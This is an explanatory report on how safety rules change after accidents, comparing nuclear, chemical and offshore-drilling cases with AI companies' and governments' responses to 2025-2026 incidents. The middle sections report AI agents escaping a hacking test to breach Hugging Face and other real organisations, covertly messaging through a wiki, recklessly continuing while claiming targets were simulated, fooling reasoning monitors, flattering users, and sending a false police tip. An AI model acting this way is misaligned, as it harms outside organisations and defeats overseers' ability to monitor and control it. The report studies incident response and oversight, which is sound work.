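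Congress did much less. The House passed a broad offshore drilling bill on 30 July 2010, two weeks after engineers stopped the leak, but the Senate never passed it. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, by contrast, Congress passed a major law within 17 months. It had been deadlocked over oil-spill liability since 1975, so it already had several versions of a bill to choose from.

An agency can act faster than Congress, but the next administration can rewrite the agency's rules. Changing a law takes another vote in Congress, so no administration could by itself cancel the double-hull requirement for oil tankers in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The act gave owners until 2015 to replace the last tankers without double hulls.

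The oil industry copied INPO only in part. A presidential commission recommended an independent safety institute. In 2011 the oil companies set up the Center for Offshore Safety, but they put it inside the American Petroleum Institute, which also lobbies for them. They may have had less reason than nuclear companies to police one another, because one company's offshore blowout does not threaten the others' survival the way a meltdown does in nuclear power.

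For these accidents, dates give a rough idea of how long the pressure lasted.

| Accident | First major response | Later major rule | First major limit or reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | INPO, December 1979 | NRC requirements, 1980 | Limit on new requirements, 1985 |
| Bhopal, December 1984 | Disclosure law, October 1986 | EPA prevention rule, June 1996 | Less public information, August 1999 |
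| Deepwater Horizon, April 2010 | Drilling rules, October 2010 | Well control rule, April 2016 | Well control rule relaxed, May 2019 |
| West, Texas, April 2013 | Presidential order, August 2013 | EPA prevention rule, January 2017 | Most of it repealed, December 2019 |

In every case, the first response came within two years of the accident, and the first major limit or reversal came about 6 to 15 years after it. The table can't show how much of each later rule was due to the accident. For example, deaths in Texas also contributed to the 1990 chemical law, and some reversals would probably have happened after any change of president.

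### Rules that did not need a disaster

People who work in safety often say that regulations are "written in blood". Three Mile Island led to new regulations although nobody died, but it was still an expensive and frightening accident, so it doesn't show whether governments ever act on analysis alone.

Balleisen and colleagues mention the US Acid Rain Program of 1990, which limited sulphur dioxide from power plants without a crisis to prompt it. But scientists had been measuring damage to lakes and forests for years, so although the programme shows that a rule can be made without a sudden event, it doesn't show that one can be made before any harm occurs.

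Aerosol sprays are a clearer case of regulation without a prior accident. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, calculated that the gases in many spray cans could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere and so cause more skin cancer. The United States banned most of these sprays in 1978, when nobody could identify a victim and seven years before researchers reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The ban was easier because manufacturers had cheap substitutes and many customers had already stopped buying the sprays. Refrigerators and air conditioners used the same group of gases but were harder to change, and governments did not agree to cut those uses until 1987, after researchers had reported the hole.

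In 1975, Rasmussen's team found that losing all outside power and all backup generators at once could contribute substantially to the risk at some nuclear plants. The NRC formally listed this as an unresolved problem in 1980, proposed a rule in March 1986, a month before Chernobyl, and adopted it in June 1988. The rule required every plant to show that it could keep its reactor cool for a set time without either source of power. No such failure had damaged a US reactor, but there had been precursors in which plants lost outside power or generators failed to start.

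A regulator can adopt a costly safety rule without a disaster. But this rule came 13 years after the study, while the requirements that followed Three Mile Island took less than two years. That accident also contributed to the rule, because the NRC might otherwise have continued to distrust the method behind it. The analysts had worked mostly from the record of American power failures, which were usually short. Most plants had to prepare for only four or eight hours without power, much less than the outage at Fukushima.

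## What AI companies changed after incidents

An AI company can change its own safety rules within hours because it needs no vote or public consultation, whereas the NRC took 13 years to turn one finding of the Reactor Safety Study into a rule. The company can drop its rules just as quickly, and outsiders often have only the company's statement as evidence that anything changed.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

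On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By 27 April, staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

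Researchers already knew that AI models tend to flatter. In 2023, a team at Anthropic found flattery in five leading AI assistants, and found that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged flattery, but it didn't require new models to pass a test for flattery before release.

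The update scored well on the tests OpenAI did run, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' feedback and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The user trial was weak evidence about this hazard. People tend to like flattery, so a more flattering model should do well in a trial that measures how much people like it. The update had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably contributed to the problem. The training and the trial could therefore both favor flattery, which made the trial less likely to catch the problem.

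Testers may feel uneasy before many launches that turn out fine, so hindsight bias could make their doubts look more significant than they were. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch without cancelling it, and a few more days of testing might have shown what was bothering the testers.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trials looked good. It also began adding tests for flattery to its release process, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. These changes closely match what went wrong. But outsiders can't easily tell whether testers' judgement has ever blocked a release, because a blocked release may never become public.

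Concern continued after OpenAI withdrew the update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (July 2025) compared the company's statements about flattery with its actions, after a newspaper article described people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling".

### Changes for teenage users

OpenAI had also concluded from the April episode that many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It admitted that this use had not been a primary focus and said the issue would become a larger part of its safety work.

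In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his suicide. He had died two weeks before the update that made the chatbot more flattering, so withdrawing that update could not have fixed any fault in the chatbot that contributed to his death. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It announced parental controls a week later and launched them at the end of September. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the chatbot is unavailable, and receive a warning if the system detects signs of possible self-harm. In January 2026 the company began using software to estimate which users were under 18 and give them a more restricted version.

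A mother in Florida sued Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional AI characters, in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company announced a separate model for teenagers within two months, but it did not stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters until November 2025.

Anyone with an account can check that parental controls exist, but the controls help only families who set them up. Age estimation can reach the others, but it misses some teenagers and wrongly flags some adults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers, and the software identifies 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of adults. It would miss 10 teenagers and restrict 45 adults, who would make up a third of everyone it flagged. If the company adjusted the software to flag fewer adults, it would miss more teenagers.

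### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On the same day in August, OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. Together they give an unusually full record of what staff knew beforehand.

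| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board and finds cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continue |
| 27 June | A security tool flags unusual activity, and responders trace it to the hacking test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 7 July | Agents' activity makes an internal service crash | Staff close the security holes they know about and restart hacking tests |
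| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | No response |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | No response |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announces a breach | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flags activity inside OpenAI's systems | Staff investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Investigators link the activity to Hugging Face | OpenAI informs Hugging Face |
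| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |

The alert on 27 June is the hardest to excuse. It was real, and investigators correctly traced it to agents in the test, but they seem to have underestimated how much it mattered. Agents are supposed to attack things in a hacking test, so the investigators may have thought the test was working as intended. Outsiders can't be sure, because OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning, an omission that *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes.

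In early July staff treated the crash as an ordinary security fault. They repaired the affected service, told its manufacturer about the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day the agents got back onto the internet by another route. Staff had fixed one occurrence but not the underlying hazard, as the FAA's inspector had with Eastern's oil leaks. The agents were still looking for ways out. The leaders who handled the crash did not know how significant the agents' messages to one another were, although another team had seen some of this activity in May.

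OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how serious the lapse was. In the technical report, OpenAI conceded only that some early signals "could have" led to a faster response, but in the summary it wrote that they "should have". The second account is more convincing, since pausing one test for a day would have caused little disruption.

OpenAI found out about the Hugging Face breach partly by luck. The alert on 19 July was about its agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, not what they had done to Hugging Face a week earlier. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that such a delay could have mattered much more if the agents had attacked a bank or a hospital.

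### Monitoring that did not cover the tests

OpenAI already had software that checked its models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. The software monitored many of the company's most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests that led to the breach.

The company had removed other safeguards from these tests because it wanted to measure how well the models could hack without them. That is a good reason to switch off a filter that refuses hacking requests, but not to leave the agents unmonitored, since a monitor that only reads their reasoning need not make them worse at hacking.

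OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The estimate is probably optimistic because OpenAI tested the monitors on the same incident it had investigated to improve them. Staff had also received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the test continue, so another alert would have helped only if they had responded differently.

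### What gained priority at OpenAI

OpenAI paused *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, on the latest models it intended to release. On 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also stopped all training and use of the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the company delayed its next major model, Astra, which it has since released.

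The pause is good evidence that OpenAI's priorities changed, because the company gave up time that its competitors could use. But OpenAI attributed the stricter rules to Astra's own abilities as well as to the breach, and many of its new alignment measures were in development before July. The incident probably helped those measures much as disasters help bills that legislators have already drafted.

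The company also now requires its software to monitor the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For models in Astra's class, the requirement covers all tool use.

OpenAI staff now have 30 minutes to establish that an alert of the highest severity is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas in the discussion before the Challenger launch it fell on the engineers who wanted to delay.

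The rule might have stopped the test on 27 June, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. But it would have applied only if the alert counted as severe, and OpenAI was still defining its severity levels when it announced the rule. Half an hour is also a long time for an agent, since agents in the July breach sometimes moved from one step to the next within minutes. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown.

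Pausing on an uncertain alert can be worthwhile even if most alerts are harmless. If each pause costs $200,000 and a breach would cost $50 million, pausing every time saves money when more than 1 alert in 250 would otherwise lead to a breach. After 100 harmless alerts, staff may still start dismissing alerts too readily. Anthropic had this problem in its training, where human reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings from its automated monitors as false positives.

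Another priority was teaching agents to stop, and OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards a model for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the hacking test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. The training could help outside hacking tests too, since customers also give agents impossible tasks by mistake. But if the reward is too generous, agents may learn to give up on tasks that are merely difficult.

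OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Its August account leaves out how many people moved, what work they stopped and when they would return, so it is difficult to judge how much the move reduced work on other hazards.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests for similar events. It found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with an outside contractor. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

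A competitor's accident prompted Anthropic to search its records for incidents, and it stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the search. The incidents dated back as far as April, so the evidence had been in its records for up to three months before the company looked.

While gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records, had an AI model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious.

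Further investigation also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July the company had considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. Researchers later reran parts of the most worrying case, which involved a model called Mythos 5, with stronger evidence that the targets were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their task recklessly. The company said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote.

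The two explanations lead to different priorities. If the open internet connection was the main problem, checking connections before each test would largely solve it. If the models are also reckless, the company has to change how it trains them, because some other safeguard will eventually fail too. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The drop is considerable, but 30% is still far too high for a model that might encounter a real system.

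Anthropic's tests also raise a doubt about OpenAI's main remedy. Anthropic's new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Monitors that could block actions in real time reliably caught such behaviour. OpenAI's system examines actions as well as reasoning, so it may not have the same weakness, but the company should test it on a model that misdescribes its actions, whether sincerely or conveniently.

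### What Anthropic changed

In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described software that detects attempts to leave a test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow new rules. By default, tests must have no internet access, and testers should confirm beforehand that the task can be solved. They must also tell the model what is off limits.

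Some of Anthropic's largest changes came before it knew about any of these incidents. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, including some that a model could pass by cheating. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and most teams had finished this work by early summer. Staff had seen models becoming more capable and agents becoming more common inside the company. So an AI company can raise a hazard's priority based on analysis and minor warnings.

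This effort largely overlooked the tests, especially those run by outsiders, and OpenAI had the same gap. Tests of hacking ability are unusually risky because they combine a strong incentive for an agent to break in with weakened safeguards and thousands of attempts. Both companies had concentrated on training and everyday internal use, perhaps because a test with only fictional targets seems harmless.

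Anthropic later tested whether cheating in training could cause this kind of behaviour. It trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating, and in simulations the model broke out of its environment and attacked other systems. The company's ordinary models did not go as far. This result supports fixing the training tasks, though Anthropic does not think cheating was the only cause of its incidents.

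The searches kept turning up problems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes models submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around restrictions on data, among other things. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier ones, but it still cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The cut covers all internal evaluations until the company is confident that it can control its agents, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*.

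Because of this restriction, tests may miss the behaviour that matters most to the many customers who use agents on the live web. Anthropic can replace some of the web with stored copies, but a model may behave differently if it detects that the pages are copies.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made a similar change. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%) the model took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people or organisations. Internet access is no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The first three incidents in Anthropic's own search involved only six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The two rates cover different models and count different things, but they show how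 a low overall rate can hide a high rate under particular conditions.

Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. One company's incident therefore led to changes or disclosures beyond that company within weeks. The aviation industry took decades to build a system for sharing such lessons. AI companies have no comparable system, so sharing depends on what each company chooses to publish.

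### Reasons to doubt that priorities changed

Outside researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had reportedly made to a German-language coding wiki, starting in mid-May. Reuters reported that the company had known about the edits for weeks and kept quiet while it dealt with the reaction to the Hugging Face breach, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI replied that the case resembled others it had already described, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such events. It promised to publish a framework for reporting them.

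The lack of a standard is a fair point, but an incident's resemblance to an earlier one is a poor reason not to disclose it. A second similar incident is evidence of how often agents behave this way, even if it reveals nothing new about what they can do. The wiki's owners also had an interest in knowing who was editing their site, even if OpenAI had seen the behaviour before.

Other cases came to light later, but most had happened before the new rules, so they are evidence of how widespread the problem had been rather than evidence that the rules failed. Сизов mentions OpenAI agents that worked together to break into websites, including some belonging to the Australian government. One of those breaches happened in June, but the government did not hear about it until September. By contrast, OpenAI informed Hugging Face within a day of finding evidence of the connection.

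In August 2026 OpenAI reportedly closed its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, a machine-written summary of news coverage, describes this as a loss of dedicated oversight. Closing a team doesn't necessarily reduce the work, and people who work alongside the engineers may have more influence than a separate group. But work shared by several teams is easier to postpone, and the late-May warning had already shown how information could get lost between teams. OpenAI's August report still refers to its Preparedness Framework and to an internal safety group that reviews its safeguards. The number of people now doing the Preparedness team's former work would be more informative than either fact.

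For years, staff have described pressure to move quickly. When Jan Leike, who helped lead a safety research team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In April 2025, people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that testers sometimes had only days for work that had once taken months, and attributed this to competition. These accounts came before the July breach, so they can't show whether the company changed afterwards. People who resign or speak to reporters may also be more dissatisfied than their colleagues.

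By its own description, Anthropic was producing new training tasks faster than its systems could check them by spring 2026. Some of its leaders and many of its employees later signed a letter calling for coordination on the pace of AI development. Anthropic said it would welcome a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down. A company can pause alone for a few weeks, as Anthropic and one other company did, but a longer pause puts it further behind if its rivals keep going.

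### Which changes are documented

The companies' announcements mix finished work with plans. OpenAI's technical report lists measures under the heading "Changes made", but many of them are unfinished, such as tools the company "is developing" and a protocol that "will" set out who decides what.

| Change | State when the company described it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws the GPT-4o update | Done, April 2025 | Users could see it |
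| Bad behaviour can block an OpenAI release | Promised, May 2025 | Very little |
| OpenAI adds parental controls | Done, September 2025 | Anyone can try them |
| OpenAI pauses training | Partly in force, August 2026 | The delay to Astra |
| OpenAI monitors tests and training | Required, with coverage still growing, August 2026 | Very little |
| OpenAI pauses within 30 minutes of a severe alert | Expected of staff, with automatic shutdown still a plan, August 2026 | Very little |
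| OpenAI trains agents to stop safely | Under way, August 2026 | How released models handle impossible tasks |
| Anthropic blocks escape attempts | In use, August 2026 | Very little |
| Anthropic cuts live web access in internal tests | In force, October 2026 | Very little |
| OpenAI sets standards for disclosing incidents | Promised after the wiki report | Whether later disclosures follow them |

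The best-documented changes are those that customers can see or that delay a product. The measures most relevant to the Hugging Face breach are internal to the companies, and the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research did not cover OpenAI's remedies. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it at least eight weeks and access to staff and records beyond the dates of the incidents, so it may learn more.

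"Very little" doesn't mean that the companies are lying. OpenAI disclosed embarrassing details, such as the decision of 27 June, and Anthropic publicly corrected its own explanation. They probably wouldn't have done this if they cared only about appearances. But an honest company can still let a rule lapse once staff are tired of alerts and a release is late. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot". It could make its response easier to check by regularly publishing how many severe alerts it received, how many led to a pause within 30 minutes, and how many its staff dismissed as false.

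## How governments responded to AI incidents

Unless a law requires an AI company to report an incident, the company decides how much to disclose and when. California and the EU both had reporting laws before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But legislators had written them mainly for incidents that kill or injure people or do serious damage, and nobody was hurt in the breach.

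### Reporting duties before July 2026

As of July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced ones. Developers choose their own safety practices, but large developers must publish theirs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules.

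Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Mayer Brown (2025) lists four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
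- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophe here means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. If thieves copied a company's most dangerous model, the company would not have to report the theft under the first heading until someone was hurt.

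The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk". DLA Piper (2025) notes that the industry has criticised many terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident as vague or undefined. The Act sets no fixed deadline for these reports, but OpenAI has signed a code of practice that does, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

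| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | The four kinds of incident above | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for other serious harm |
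| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (since August 2026) |

Under California's statute, which CounselStack reproduces, an incident report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The state keeps these reports out of its public records and will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. The law also protects some employees who raise concerns, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

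### Why the breach fell below California's threshold

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting under the state's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already explained why it might not in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm of a sort that had not occurred. The fourth, deception, requires an incident to meet all three of its conditions.

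The first condition is that the model deceived its developer. OpenAI's agents got around its restrictions and used stolen answers, but they may have been using every available means to finish the task, without trying to hide what they did. The second is that the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it. This condition was arguably met, since OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack assigned targets, not whether they would attack a real company. The third, a materially higher catastrophic risk, is the hardest to show, because the breach did limited damage, far short of 50 deaths.

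Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the law obliges a company to report an incident only once the company knows how dangerous it was, but officials need the report to find that out. They wrote in July, before OpenAI published its technical report, so they had little evidence about deception, but this objection doesn't depend on it.

Even if the incident had met the reporting threshold, the public would not have learned much. OpenAI could have sent the state a few confidential sentences, whereas its voluntary report described the warnings its staff had missed.

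State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, but only if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Lawyers could have argued about the third condition in much the same way.

### Why OpenAI notified the EU

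OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, although it may not have had to. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that the breach did not clearly cause any of the harms in the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report this breach, but that similar breaches might not have to be reported in future.

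The duty also may not have applied to the model mainly responsible for the breach, because it takes effect only after a company has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI had never released that one. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, if OpenAI was already offering it in Europe.

OpenAI had good reasons to report anyway. It had signed the code of practice, and the Commission could soon impose large fines. The Commission also says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The vagueness that companies complain about may also have encouraged reporting, since a company unsure whether it must report has a reason to do so when the possible fine is large. California's narrower definition gave OpenAI a defensible reason not to report there.

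OpenAI also filed a report about the German wiki its agents had been using to exchange messages. A Commission spokesperson would not tell reporters when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay. Outside researchers had found those agents, and a reporting deadline does little to help when the company hasn't noticed the incident. By mid-October, according to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office had judged OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face breach insufficient and opened an investigation.

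### New measures from July to December

The table gives the status of each measure in early December 2026.

| Date | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | House "kill switch" bill | Proposed |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 | A company's request |
| September | Senate talks on a "duty of care" | Proposed |
| 18 September | California executive order | Binding on state agencies; they have delivered recommendations |
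| Late September | White House accord with AI companies | Voluntary |
| 9 October | White House tells developers to disclose incidents immediately | A demand without a specific reporting law behind it |
| 16 October | Guidance from three federal agencies | Voluntary |
| November | Australia considers tougher rules | Planned |
| 7 December | California bills AB 1 and SB 27 | Proposed |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect | Binding from then |

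The House bill appeared two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. According to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), it would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. That power would not have stopped the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI itself didn't know about it until a week later. A kill switch also needs a reporting requirement, because the government can't act on incidents it doesn't know about. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January.

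OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53, but in August it became the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, which would close an important gap. But it defined a serious incident as behaviour that could both bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face breach but probably not the wiki incident, in which agents filled a site with messages, or an agent deleting its own logs.

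Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) came two years after he vetoed tougher rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order cites AI agents that worked together to defeat security measures, and people who apparently tried to use AI to make biological weapons. It also mentions a law Newsom had signed that month to certify independent organisations that check AI models for safety risks.

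In November 2026, California published AI safety recommendations that include independent testing during training, wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The state could also limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to act quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

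Legislators proposed two bills, AB 1 and SB 27, before January. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review by a commentator who supports both bills, describes AB 1 as SB 53 with real enforcement and outside evaluators working inside the companies. SB 27 would go much further by limiting how much of their computing power companies can use for AI research and development. Neither bill has passed, and both could still change a good deal.

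New York's and Illinois's laws shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but define a reportable incident in essentially the same way as California's SB 53. So a second Hugging Face breach in early 2027 might not be reportable in any of the three states.

The federal government has no general reporting law for AI incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes other rules that might apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. In September senators were discussing a duty of care, under which AI companies would have to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. Another federal bill would require reports of dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human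 oversight. On 30 November Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report AI breakouts.

The White House acted without Congress. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's new AI task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and soon put a senior defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. Companies may well comply to stay on good terms with the government, but the demand included no legal definition of an incident and no penalty for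 failing to disclose one.

### The Medicare breach and when the clock starts

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the break-in before it told the government, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings instead of completing its investigation first. In November, Information Age reported that Australia was planning a crackdown on AI.

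The delay was avoidable. A company can first report only that an intrusion has probably occurred and which system it affected, and send the details later. The system's owner can then look for other damage while the company investigates.

Other delays occur because companies discover incidents late. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, Hoefer reports. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. OpenAI's delay in Australia would have broken a rule requiring companies to report incidents within 15 days of discovery, but Anthropic might have met that deadline even though the police weren't told for more than two months. Such a rule can also reward poor monitoring, because companies have no deadline for incidents they don't discover. Regulators could address this by requiring companies to report both when each incident began and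 when they discovered it, and by asking about long gaps between the two.

### The federal guidance of October 2026

The most detailed US response so far is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). These agencies handle technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, respectively. For advanced AI, the document uses "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term.

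Its definition of a control incident covers significant breaches of an operator's limits or oversight that nobody told the agent to commit, whether or not they harm an outsider. A *near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

An agent that deleted its own logs against orders would count as a control incident. If file permissions stopped it, the attempt would probably be a near miss. If an agent leaked a customer's data because it followed instructions an attacker had hidden on a web page, the leak would not be a control incident, since the instructions came from somebody else, but it could be a cybersecurity incident. The agencies explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The Hugging Face breach was both a control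 incident and a cybersecurity incident.

The guidance sets out ten practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical limits on agents. 2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test the monitors and protect them. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Contain the activity and shut it down. |
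| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before restarting. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with anyone affected. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

Some of the advice closely matches what went wrong over the summer. The agencies advise companies to let agents reach only an approved list of network addresses where possible, look for hidden ways that agents could communicate, and assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. If OpenAI had followed the seventh practice, it would have checked its containment before restarting its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before agents got out again. According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), the agencies also want senior executives more involved in decisions to pause or restart work, and warn against relying only on AI to monitor other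 AI.

The guidance sets up channels for companies to report control incidents and near misses to the three agencies. It also asks for logs that are hard to tamper with, a root cause analysis and a written review afterwards, according to Hoefer. This would give officials much more information than SB 53's short statement, but companies can ignore all of the guidance. The agencies also left a common severity score for future work, so for now companies may rate similar incidents differently, which will make their reports hard to compare.

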